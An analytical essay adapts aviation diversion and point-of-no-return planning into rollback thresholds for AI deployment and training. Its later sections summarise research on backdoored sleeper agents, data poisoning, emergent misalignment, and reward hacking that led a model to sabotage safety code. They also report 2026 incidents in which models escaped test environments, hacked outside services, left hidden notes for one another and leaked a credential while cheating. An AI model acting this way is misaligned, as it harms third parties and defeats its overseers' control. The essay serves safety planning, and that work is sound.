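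*Defense Daily* doubted that captains and dispatchers would always cancel a flight when the destination was clear but the weather at the only diversion airport was uncertain, because they might be under subtle pressure to go.

### Preclude and protect

Fuel and diversion airports matter only once something has gone wrong. The FAA calls its overall approach "preclude and protect", which means preventing diversions where possible and making sure that any diversion ends safely. Prevention includes reliable engines, inspections before each extended flight and constant monitoring of engine oil use. How far a jet may fly from an airport depends on how well prevention works.

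The main measure is the number of in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets the rates that each combination of aircraft and engine must meet across the world fleet. The eCFR sets separate rates for individual airlines, and an airline that exceeds its rate must look for a systemic cause and report to the FAA within 30 days.

| Maximum diversion time | Rate required for the type, per 1,000 engine-hours | Rate above which an airline must investigate |
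| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

(Airlines with a 207-minute limit in the North Pacific follow the 0.03 rate.)

The limits widened as engines improved. In 1936, airlines flying twin-engine aircraft had to show that their routes had landing fields at least every 100 miles. The 60-minute rule dates from 1953. The FAA first allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, then 120 minutes more generally in 1985 and 180 in 1988. It added the 207-minute limit for the North Pacific in 2000, and the 2007 rules allowed 240 minutes in certain areas and longer diversions between specific pairs of cities.

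Regulators usually wanted service experience before they extended a limit. An engine type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours, and an airline had to operate for a year with a 120-minute limit before moving to 180 minutes. Even 250,000 hours is a fairly thin record, because an engine type with 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would have only about five shutdowns in that time.

Extended flights by twin-engine airliners grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but rates have since fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits design changes and maintenance programmes that manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets within the limits. The limits therefore seem to have helped improve reliability, which later justified relaxing them.

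Manufacturers can also get approval without a service record. Federal Register (2003) describes special conditions from 1994 that let the Boeing 777 seek 180-minute approval as soon as it was certified. A manufacturer taking this route must show that it has fixed relevant problems from its earlier aircraft, fly test diversions of the maximum length on one engine, and track and resolve any faults it finds. This is encouraging for setting thresholds for a new AI model, since its developer won't have years of experience with it either. But Boeing could shut down an engine over a safe area and measure what happened, and it had good reason to expect the faults of earlier jets to be relevant.

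Exceeding a shutdown rate doesn't automatically cost an airline its approval, because a small fleet can exceed it by bad luck. The FAA gives an example with a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. A fleet of 100 twin-engine jets flying 10 hours a day runs its engines for 730,000 hours a year, so it can have seven shutdowns and stay within the limit. A fleet of 10 jets has a rate of 0.014 after one shutdown, which counts toward its average for 12 months. The FAA would look at the causes and what the airline had done about them before taking further action. A threshold for a rare AI failure would have the same problem, and a developer may run only a few frontier models at a time.

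Shutdown rates can also make a flight look safer than it is if both engines are likely to fail for the same reason. Take a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours and a three-hour diversion. If failures are independent, the chance that the remaining engine also stops during the diversion is about 6 in 100,000. If just one shutdown in a thousand has a cause that stops both engines, the chance rises to about 106 in 100,000, or nearly 18 times as much. (*Defense Daily* puts the increase at 1,668 times, but its figure fits a shared cause in one shutdown out of ten.)

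To address this, the maintenance rules generally forbid airlines from working on the same critical system of both engines during one visit. When an airline can't avoid it, either a different technician must do each job or a second qualified person must supervise. In both cases, someone must test the result.

According to the working group, half of all diversions have non-technical causes such as illness or violent passengers, and only half of the rest involve an engine. A good engine shutdown record is therefore relevant to only about one diversion in four.

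### Five conditions and three accidents

The method can be relied on only if all of these conditions hold:

- Planners have listed the failure in advance.
- They know how the aircraft will perform after it.
- The crew can measure whatever is running out, such as fuel.
- There is a safe place to go, and it will still be safe when they get there.
- The emergency leaves enough time to reach it.

Whether an airport is a safe place to land depends on the emergency. A remote airfield may be fine for a jet with a failed engine but have no hospital nearby for a passenger with a heart attack. The head of a company that advises airlines on medical emergencies told *Defense Daily* that, for this reason, it is sometimes better to continue the flight. The ETP for a medical emergency shows only which airport the plane can reach sooner, so the crew still has to ask whether a doctor there could treat the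 passenger.

In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with more fuel than the rules required. Portuguese investigators found that mechanics had fitted mismatched parts to the right engine, so a fuel pipe rubbed against a hydraulic pipe and cracked over the Atlantic. When a warning showed that one side of the aircraft had less fuel than the other, the crew opened a valve to feed the right engine from the left tanks, which sent fuel from those tanks to the leak.

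The crew at first suspected that a computer fault had caused the fuel readings. They turned towards the Azores, but the right engine stopped about half an hour later and the left one 13 minutes after that. The jet glided for about 65 nautical miles before landing, and everyone survived.

The crew had a diversion airport within reach, but every fuel figure in the plan was based on the assumption that fuel left the tanks only through the engines. With a leak, a point of no return (PNR) computed before departure is of little use. The ETP still shows which airport is closer, but the aircraft may not reach either one. A valve meant to keep both engines supplied also allowed a fault in one to stop the other, and a shutdown rate can hide this kind of shared cause.

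In response to this accident and a 1983 flight that had taken off with too little fuel, the FAA required new aircraft designs for extended operations to warn the crew when the remaining fuel is not enough to reach the destination, early enough to divert safely. The warning must allow for a possible leak. Existing twin-engine types could still receive approval for up to 180 minutes without this warning. FAA guidance also recommends training crews to subtract the fuel burned by the engines from the starting fuel and compare the result with the gauges. A growing difference may indicate a leak, but the check helps only if the crew believes the result.

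The air ambulance jet that ditched off Norfolk Island in November 2009 had no leak or engine failure. The ATSB could work out afterwards where its points of no return had been. The forecast before departure was good enough for the crew to expect a normal landing, and Australian rules at the time didn't require an air ambulance flight to carry enough fuel to divert to another airport.

While the jet could still divert, the crew received a report of lower cloud at the island than forecast. They didn't reconsider the destination because of it. Controllers in Fiji failed to pass on an amended forecast that might have changed their minds. By the time the crew understood how bad the weather was, they no longer had enough fuel to divert. They tried to land four times in the dark and then ditched in the sea. All six people on board survived.

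The arithmetic would have given a usable answer in this accident, but the crew needed a reason to check the weather and fuel again before the PNR, and a clear idea of what weather should make them turn away. The US rules for extended flights require a check at the entry point, but on a long route that can be hours before the PNR. For AI, the equivalent would be a test result that somebody reads and acts on while a rollback is still useful.

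In September 1998, less than an hour after Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva, the pilots noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. A few minutes later they reported smoke and turned towards Halifax in Canada, about 60 nautical miles away. The MD-11 had fuel, a working crew and an airport nearby, but a fire was spreading above the cockpit ceiling, where there were no smoke detectors or fire-suppression system. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 21 minutes after the pilots first noticed the smell, killing all 229 people on board.

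Canada's Transportation Safety Board calculated that even if the crew had headed for Halifax at the first smell, the fire would have made a safe landing impossible before they got there, so a better turn-back point would have made no difference. The certified suppression times didn't apply because the fire wasn't in a cargo hold. The fire also damaged the instruments and controls the crew would have needed for any diversion.

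*Defense Daily* reports that many serious fires destroy an aircraft within tens of minutes of the first smoke. On an extended flight, the nearest airport may be three hours away. Most smoke in flight is far less serious, but a crew can't always tell at the start, so pilots are strongly advised to land as soon as they can. When a fire can destroy an aircraft before it reaches an airport, safety depends almost entirely on prevention. After flammable insulation fed the Swissair fire, the FAA ordered airlines in 2000 to replace the same material on hundreds of other aircraft. Prevention would probably matter as much for an AI fault that did irreversible harm within minutes.

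## Writing the same calculation for an AI hazard

The aviation method combines a hazard, how the aircraft flies after it, a resource that runs down, a refuge and a clock. Each has a rough counterpart in AI development. The translation below is constructed by analogy, and its worked examples use made-up figures.

Suppose an update to a coding model makes it put security flaws into the software it writes for customers.

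| Part | Loss of cabin pressure | Faulty coding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | The cabin loses pressure over the ocean | The updated model writes insecure code |
| Degraded behaviour | Slower flight and more fuel per mile at 10,000 feet | Number of flaws the model adds per day |
| Resource | Fuel above the reserve | Harm the developer will accept before the rollback is complete |
| Refuge | A diversion airport with good enough weather | An earlier version without the fault |
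| Clock | Flying time to the airport | Response time |

The resource is the part of the calculation that fits AI worst. A jet's fuel can be measured with a gauge, and nobody disputes that the jet needs it. For an AI hazard, the resource is the amount of harm the developer chooses to accept, and two companies with the same model could choose amounts that differ by a factor of a hundred.

The response time for an AI hazard also has to include the time it takes to notice the problem. A crew usually notices an engine failure or a loss of pressure within seconds, so planners count only the flying time, but a developer might not hear about insecure code for weeks.

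### Harm that becomes permanent at a known moment

Some harm becomes permanent at a moment the developer can put in a calendar, such as the publication of a model's weights. The latest time a fault can begin and still leave room for a rollback is:

```
latest start = t_permanent − (detection + decision + execution + margin)
```

Suppose a company releases a model through its own app on 1 June and plans to publish the weights on 1 July. It expects to need 14 days to detect a fault, two to decide what to do and one to withdraw the model and cancel publication, and it adds a week's margin. That makes 24 days, so 7 June is the latest a fault can start and still leave enough time. The company should catch a fault present at release in time. But if users discover a dangerous way to use the model on 20 June, the company will probably not find out until 4 July, three days after the weights are published.

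Bringing publication forward to 15 June would move the latest start to 22 May, before the release. The company could no longer count on a rollback and would need a pre-release gate that finds the fault before 1 June. Hazards that do permanent harm within minutes have the same problem. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, could wire money to a thief a minute after starting work. If the company takes an hour to notice, even an immediate rollback would come too late to stop the transfer.

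But a gate can only catch faults that exist when the developer runs it. In *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out that people can make a released model more capable by giving it new tools or finding better ways to prompt it. If a hazard begins this way and does permanent harm quickly, neither a gate nor a rollback is enough. The developer could instead try to delay t_permanent, for example by holding an agent's payments for 24 hours or keeping backups of anything it deletes. Flight planners do something similar when they choose a route that stays closer to airports.

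The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a margin for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that fail. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers often leave it out. Unlike an airline that skipped its 5 per cent allowance for wind, these developers may not know even roughly how much they have left out.

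### Harm that builds up

A fault in a widely used model may have no single deadline. The harm builds up for as long as the fault lasts:

```
residual harm = harm rate × response time
```

Suppose 100 million people use a model every day, and the company takes three days to detect a fault, one day to decide on a rollback and half a day to restore the old version. Over those 4.5 days, the exposure is 450 million user-days, where a user-day is one person using the model on one day. Releasing the model to only 1 per cent of users would reduce the exposure to 4.5 million user-days. A fault that seriously harms one person per million user-days would harm 450 people in the full release and four or five in the smaller one.

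Responding faster helps much less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for fast-moving failures. If these removed the decision day, exposure would fall from 450 million user-days to 350 million. They also suggest limiting how many prompts people can send. If the company cut use to a tenth as soon as it detected the fault, and harm fell in proportion, the exposure would be equivalent to 315 million user-days.

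A small release reduces harm a hundredfold only if the company detects the fault just as quickly with fewer users, and it may well not. Suppose the company notices the fault only after it has harmed 300 people. That takes three days in the full release and 300 days in the small one. During the decision and the rollback, the fault harms another 150 people in the full release and one or two in the small one. The totals are 450 and about 302, so releasing to 1 per cent of users prevents a third of the harm instead of 99 per cent. A staged release works much better if staff watch the small group more closely than they could watch the public.

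A developer could also turn the formula round to get a limit on the size of a release:

```
largest release = acceptable harm / (harm per user-day × response time)
```

If the company will accept at most 10 serious injuries, with the same fault and a 4.5-day response, it can release the model to about 2.2 million people. This limit on users is probably the closest equivalent to a fuel-based point of no return (PNR), because with more users the company couldn't complete a rollback without exceeding its injury limit.

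The developer can do this calculation without knowing how likely the fault is. Aviation planners don't need to know how likely a failure is either, because they assume it happens and work out what follows. The FAA cites estimates of the rate of cabin pressure loss that mostly range from one per million flight-hours to one per ten million, and this tenfold uncertainty doesn't affect the turn-back point.

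The developer does need to know how much harm the fault would do each day. For aircraft, Airbus has counted nearly 3,000 losses of cabin pressure since 1959, and handbooks give speed and fuel use at 10,000 feet. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk modelling for frontier AI as still in its early stages, and note that some hazards, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical data. If the fault in the example is ten times as harmful as the developer assumed, the largest acceptable release falls from 2.2 million people to 220,000.

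Multiplying a rate by a time also assumes that the rate is constant and that the harm stops at the rollback. Ziosi and colleagues mention a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice in many separate chats over several months. A second month of such conversations could be much more dangerous than the first. Insecure code stays in customers' products until somebody finds it, even after a rollback. For hazards like these, the formula's result is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

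### Rolling back or fixing forward

In AI development, an equal-time point (ETP) would be the date when rolling back takes as long as fixing forward. Suppose restoring the old model takes half a day at release, plus another half-day for each week after that, because customers adapt their products to the new model. Suppose also that fixing forward always takes five days. The two times are then equal nine weeks after release. The developer should roll back if it finds a fault before then and fix forward if it finds one later.

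This works only if both options lead somewhere safe. The earlier model may have the same fault, especially if it comes from training data both versions share. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. An aircraft would be in a similar position if fog had closed the airports both behind and ahead of it.

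The repair is also unproven. If it fails, the developer has to discover that and then roll back anyway, which adds to the average time:

```
expected time, repair first = T_repair + (1 − p) × (T_check + T_rollback)
```

Here p is the chance that the repair works. Suppose a repair takes two days, checking it takes one and a rollback takes three. If the repair fails, the rollback starts only after the check, so the total is six days. With a 60 per cent chance of success, trying the repair first takes 3.6 days on average, which is longer than rolling back immediately. The repair needs a better than 75 per cent chance of success to be worth trying first, even if the rollback is certain to work.

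A failed repair is worse when it passes its check, because the developer stops looking while the harm continues. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of machine unlearning, which is meant to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model. Existing methods suppress the ability in most situations, but determined users can easily bring it back through prompting or further training. Such fragile fixes may give a company unjustified confidence and lead it to deploy a model that is no safer.

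A more basic difference is that a crew can fly only one way, whereas a developer can roll back and work on the repair at the same time. The ETP is therefore less useful in AI than in aviation. If the old model doesn't have the fault and few people depend on the new one, the developer should probably roll back first and then take its time over the repair. It loses the benefit of the new model until the repair is done.

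Developers also have options that pilots lack, since a company can switch a model off while it decides what to do, but a jet can't stop mid-flight. Besides a complete shutdown, O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on particular users, how often people can use a model, its features and its permitted uses. A shutdown could be dangerous if an emergency service depends on the model, so they recommend agreeing on a fallback with such customers in advance. They also suggest a list of approved customers who keep access when others lose it, though in one of their scenarios the company cuts off these customers too, because attackers might break into their accounts.

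### Grouping hazards by what a rollback can reverse

Airlines don't compute a separate turn-back point for every way an engine can fail. A bird strike and an oil leak can both leave a jet flying on one engine at the same speed, so they share an equal-time point (ETP). Transport Canada's *Safety Criteria for Approval of Extended Range Twin-Engine Operations (ETOPS)* defines the point by flight time alone, without mentioning the cause of the failure. A poster in *ETOPS ETP calculation* (2025), a thread on a pilots' forum, describes the three usual points as based on "being high, low or drifting down".

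The performance data that the FAA requires airlines to give their crews follows the same principle. It covers flight on one engine, flight on all engines at altitudes including 10,000 feet, and other conditions that make the aircraft perform much worse, such as ice on the airframe or deployment of a thrust reverser, which normally helps slow the jet after landing. Crews can use these figures without a complete list of possible causes.

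For AI, the equivalent would be to group hazards by how much of their effect a rollback can reverse.

| Effect of the hazard | What a rollback does | What may remain | Possible limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour confined to the model | Removes it, if the earlier version is free of the fault | Lost computing time | Age of the last clean checkpoint |
| Actions on outside systems | Stops further actions | Deleted files, payments, insecure code | Time until an action becomes final |
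| Information disclosed | Stops further disclosure | Anything people have read or copied | Usually a pre-release gate |
| Weights outside the developer's control | Nothing to existing copies | Every copy | A gate before publication, and security against theft |
| People's reliance on the model | May cause harm itself | Disrupted services and work | A cap on growth, or a fallback agreed in advance |

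The strongest argument for this grouping is that it depends largely on what the developer allows the model to do, which the developer knows before it knows what faults the model has. If a model that tries to deceive its users can only answer test questions, the fault is confined to the model, but if it has access to a company's email, the same fault can lead to disclosed information or actions on outside systems. The developer could set a limit for each kind of access without predicting deception in particular. This partly answers the objection that AI hazards are too poorly understood, since planners don't need to know why an engine stopped either.

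But these groups are much less uniform than aviation's. Actions on outside systems include saving a draft, which anyone can delete, and paying a bill, which may be final within seconds. The developer would have to divide this group again by how long each action stays reversible. Severity also varies within a group. Disclosed information could be a customer's birthday or instructions for making a pathogen, and a developer should accept far less risk of disclosing the instructions. Aviation planners can group failures by their effect on performance because an aircraft that runs out of fuel over the ocean is in mortal danger whatever the original failure was.

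A hazard can also move from one group to another. An AI agent working inside a company might copy its own weights to an outside server, which would turn an action that looked containable into one that no rollback can reverse. A flight planner has some warning of such changes because the rules already cover a jet losing cabin pressure and an engine together. AI developers would have to work out for themselves which faults can lead to others.

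Unlike the other factors, reliance makes going back more harmful the longer people have used the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models once more customers have built on them. A developer using a threshold that ignored reliance might roll back when doing so had become the more harmful choice.

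### The general form: reachability

Control theory, the mathematics of controlling systems such as aircraft and robots, has a general version of the PNR. In reachability analysis, engineers define the states that count as failure. They then work backwards to find every state from which they can't guarantee that the system will avoid failure, and the edge of this region is the PNR.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The calculation treats them as opponents in a game, with one trying to keep its distance and the other making the worst possible moves. If even perfect steering can't guarantee that the first aircraft stays clear, it is already past the point of no return, however far apart the two are at that moment.

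The result is a value for each state:

```
V(state) = the smallest distance from failure that ever occurs,
           if the controller does its best and everything else does its worst
```

According to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the system can still avoid failure if the value is zero or more, and can't if it is negative. The fuel calculation for a remote island is a simple case, where the state is the aircraft's distance from home. For the publication of a model's weights, the state is little more than the date.

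Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this idea to AI agents. In one test, an agent had to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds nine items at $9 each, for a total of $81. Removing four brings the total down to $45, so the agent can waste one of its five turns and still meet the budget. If it wastes the first two, the lowest total it can reach is $54, so it has passed the PNR with three turns left and before any money is spent.

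A monitor that looks only one step ahead can warn too late to prevent harm. In a driving simulation, Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to flag any action that would cause a crash at the next step, then paired it with a separate model trained to steer out of trouble. When that model drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 82 per cent of trials, close to the 85 per cent achieved by a controller with full information. When it took over only after the monitor's warning, it barely improved the success rate, because the warnings often came too late. A developer that set its rollback threshold at the level where harm begins would likewise risk acting too late.

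Their own system learned to look further ahead and reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of trials. But it overestimated its ability to recover, and flagged only 56 per cent of the actions it tried and failed to recover from. It also learned from a simulator, and they acknowledge that reliable simulators don't yet exist for many of the things agents do.

Reachability analysis requires the system's dynamics, the rules for how it moves from one state to the next. For two aircraft, these come from physics and from limits on how fast each can turn. Even when the dynamics are known, the standard calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 possible values for each, three variables give a million states to check and six give a trillion. An AI model in public use has far more than six variables, and nobody has equations for most of them.

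The calculation can still work in a small, closed setting. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) estimates the dynamics from records of what agents did and what happened next. Engineers first reduce the situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has permission to write there. The method then calculates the highest chance that any agent could do something irreversible during a task, and forbids actions one at a time until this chance is below a chosen limit.

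They tested the method in a simulated file system, using records of 4,000 tasks in which an agent had never done anything dangerous. A simpler method treated these records as complete, estimated zero risk and forbade nothing, so an adversarial agent could do harm every time. Their method assumed the worst about actions missing from the records, and prevented the harm by forbidding only about 4 per cent of the possible combinations of situation and action.

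They then put seven agents, six of them language models, behind one such filter and hid malicious instructions in a file in some of the trials. Without the filter, one of the models followed the instructions in 31 of 39 attacks. With it, none of the agents did anything unsafe in 1,050 trials. The filter remains valid if the developer replaces the model, so a rollback wouldn't require a new calculation.

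These results are impressive but depend on strong assumptions. Engineers must know every possible outcome of each action, though not how likely each one is. The facts they choose to describe the situation must include everything that matters, and tests can disprove this but never confirm it. The environment must stay the same, and the agent must always be able to stop safely. Pandya and colleagues object that this last assumption doesn't hold in general, because an agent that stops steering a car at high speed can cause a crash. The assumption seems reasonable for most work on files, where the agent can hand the task to a person.

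People are harder to model than files. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, model a conversation as a system whose dynamics include the user's beliefs and decisions, neither of which the AI knows. In their example, a child wants to heat some food, and a chatbot tells the child to fetch a bowl. The advice is harmless until the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave.

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that an AI system should be able to stay safe whatever people might conceivably do. They acknowledge that similar assumptions have often made automated systems overly cautious, and hope that better models of human behaviour will help. Among 100 million users, somebody could probably find a disastrous use for almost any capable model. Taken literally, Bajcsy and Fisac's standard would put the PNR before release for nearly all such models, so it would not help a developer decide which ones to release.

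## What returning to a checkpoint restores

Separate turn-back points are most likely to work while a model is still in training, because the public isn't using it yet and the developer holds almost everything needed to restore it. Loading a checkpoint restores the model itself almost perfectly. But the developer has to know which checkpoint came before the fault, and loading it doesn't undo changes the model may have made outside itself if it used tools during training.

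### What a checkpoint contains

At each step of training, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples and the software measures the error, called the loss. A program called an optimiser then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Adam, for years the standard optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the direction in which recent batches pushed it and one of how hard. A checkpoint includes these averages as well as the weights, the step number, the position in the training data and the state of any random-number generators. At four bytes for each weight and each average, a model with a trillion weights needs about 12 terabytes per checkpoint.

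To resume, the developer loads all of this back onto the chips and continues with the next batch. If the software is written carefully, the rerun can match the original run exactly. *PaLM* (Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022), a report on a Google language model with 540 billion weights, explains that training could restart from an earlier checkpoint and produce identical results.

Developers often return to checkpoints because hardware keeps failing. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most airline crews never fly a real diversion from mid-ocean, so AI developers have more real-world practice at returning to a checkpoint than most crews have at diverting.

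Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, is harder to repeat. The model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks, often with software tools, so small random differences can make a rerun diverge from the original. The result also depends on the files, programs and other models in the training environment, which a checkpoint of the model may not include.

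### What going back costs

Suppose a 90-day training run uses 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, or $4.8 million a day. If a fault begins on day 40 and the developer doesn't find it until day 60, they lose at least 20 days of computing, and possibly much more.

| Situation | Go back to | Days lost | Cost | New end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the fault known, checkpoint from just before it | Day 40 | 20 | $96 million | Day 110 |
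| Start known, but only weekly checkpoints kept | Day 35 | 25 | $120 million | Day 115 |
| Start unknown, last clean test on day 30 | Day 30 | 30 | $144 million | Day 120 |
| No clean checkpoint left | Day 0 | 60 | $288 million | Day 150 |

If the developer doesn't know when a fault began, it can narrow down the date by testing old checkpoints. If the model passed on day 30 and failed on day 60, the developer would next test the checkpoint from day 45, and each result would halve the remaining period. With daily checkpoints, five tests are enough to find the day. Even if each test took a day and all the chips stood idle meanwhile, the search would cost $24 million and save $48 million. The search works only if the test reliably detects the fault and the fault persists once it appears.

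Loading a checkpoint doesn't use it up, so the developer can return to day 40, make the same mistake and return again. A crew that turns back can't recover the fuel it has burned. A company willing to lose $100 million would reach its limit about 21 days after the fault began, but it could still go back later if it found more money. The point of no return (PNR) for a training run therefore depends mostly on budget and schedule. A true PNR occurs if the developer deletes its last clean checkpoint. Hourly checkpoints over 60 days would fill about 17,000 terabytes, which gives the developer some reason to delete them.

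A rollback loses more computing the older the fault is, while a repair may take about the same amount whatever the fault's age. Suppose a repair needs six days of computing. If the fault is eight days old, the repair is worth trying before a rollback only if it has a better than 75 per cent chance of working. If the fault is 20 days old, the chance only has to be better than 30 per cent. A developer that finds a fault later therefore has more reason to try a doubtful repair. That is reasonable if a failed repair is easy to recognise, but experiments suggest that it sometimes isn't.

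### The routine case: a sudden rise in loss

Developers already routinely roll back for one hazard, a sudden spike in training loss. The loss normally falls slowly during a long run, and after a spike the model may take a long time to recover or never do so. Chowdhery and colleagues saw about 20 spikes while training their largest model. Each time, they loaded a checkpoint from roughly 100 steps before the spike, skipped 200 to 500 batches of data and resumed training. The loss did not spike again at the same place.

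Training from a different checkpoint on the data around a spike did not produce another spike. The trouble therefore came from that data reaching the model in a particular state, not from the data alone. The problem could be fixed without being fully understood, which is encouraging for rollback as a method.

Loss spikes are unusually easy to fix by rollback, though. The software measures the loss at every step, so the start of the fault is obvious and the last clean checkpoint is recent. A spike also has no effect outside the model.

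More recent reports focus on preventing spikes. The Chinese company Moonshot changed the optimiser for Kimi K2 to stop certain values inside the model from growing too large. According to its 2025 technical report, it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, without a spike. Arcee, a US company, reported in 2026 that it had trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, also without a spike.

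Returning to a checkpoint doesn't help if the cause of the problem is still there. In 2025, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, trained a model with 32 billion weights whose loss kept spiking. After other remedies failed, the team changed the model's architecture partway through training and kept most of the weights, and the loss soon recovered. This fix forward probably saved much of the computation already done.

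### Can developers date and undo bad behaviour?

A model can become deceptive or hostile while its loss keeps falling normally. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

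The fault can have a fairly sharp beginning. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results by training much smaller models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. They confined the training to a very small add-on so that they could watch it change step by step. The add-on changed direction within a short stretch of training, and the models' behaviour shifted at about the same point. This shift was clearest when the researchers amplified the add-on's effect, so an ordinary test might have shown only a gradual decline.

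A little more training can sometimes reverse misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on a few hundred harmless examples. The measured rate of misaligned answers fell to zero in about 30 training steps. If every fault were this easy to correct, developers would have little reason to return to a checkpoint and lose 20 days of work.

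A study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is closer to real training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, its scores for other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

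In this experiment, the developer could have worked out when the fault began by watching the rate of cheating, without a separate test for sabotage. This helps in setting a threshold, because a company can often check for known tricks automatically. But the researchers had made the tricks easy to learn and knew what to look for.

Their repairs also worked less well than in the study with harmless examples. Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but the model remained misaligned in tasks where it used tools, so a developer that tested only conversations would have judged the repair a success. They also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with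 being generally untrustworthy.

The best-known failed repairs come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived three kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers tried to train it away using prompts that provoked it, some models got better at recognising the real cue and showed the behaviour only in response to it.

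This is the strongest case for returning to a checkpoint instead of trying to repair the current model, since one from before the backdoor training wouldn't contain the backdoor. But a developer that doesn't know the cue may see no reason to go back. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show how often persistent faults arise by accident.

Some faults may have no start date that is useful for choosing a checkpoint. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The larger models were trained on far more clean text, but this gave them little protection. If an attacker scattered 250 documents throughout the training data, the developer would have to find and remove them before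 a rerun would help.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) raises a similar problem with ordinary text. It trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding ones about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

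If a fault comes partly from pre-training, going back to the start of post-training leaves part of it in place. This could affect OpenAI, which cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), will build later versions on the same base model. Reusing the base model could save a great deal of computing, and is sensible if the trouble arose in post-training.

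An earlier model isn't always safer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of trials, and the newer Astra never did. A company that went back to Sol because of a different fault in Astra would have brought this behaviour back.

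### What no checkpoint restores

The test originated in a real break-in. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, OpenAI models got out of their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they also hacked four other services. For months beforehand, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed.

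If OpenAI had loaded earlier checkpoints of every model involved, Hugging Face would still have had to secure its systems and find out what the intruders had done. The message board would also have survived, and unless somebody found and deleted it, the restored agents might have read the notes and continued the others' work. For agents like these, a rollback has to include the files and services they can write to as well as their weights.

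Other developers' models have also acted on outside systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta described similar escapes, and that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

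Some of these effects have a remedy that works whatever is done with the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token, which works like a password, while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. OpenAI could cancel the token, but that can't undo anything a stranger has already done with it.

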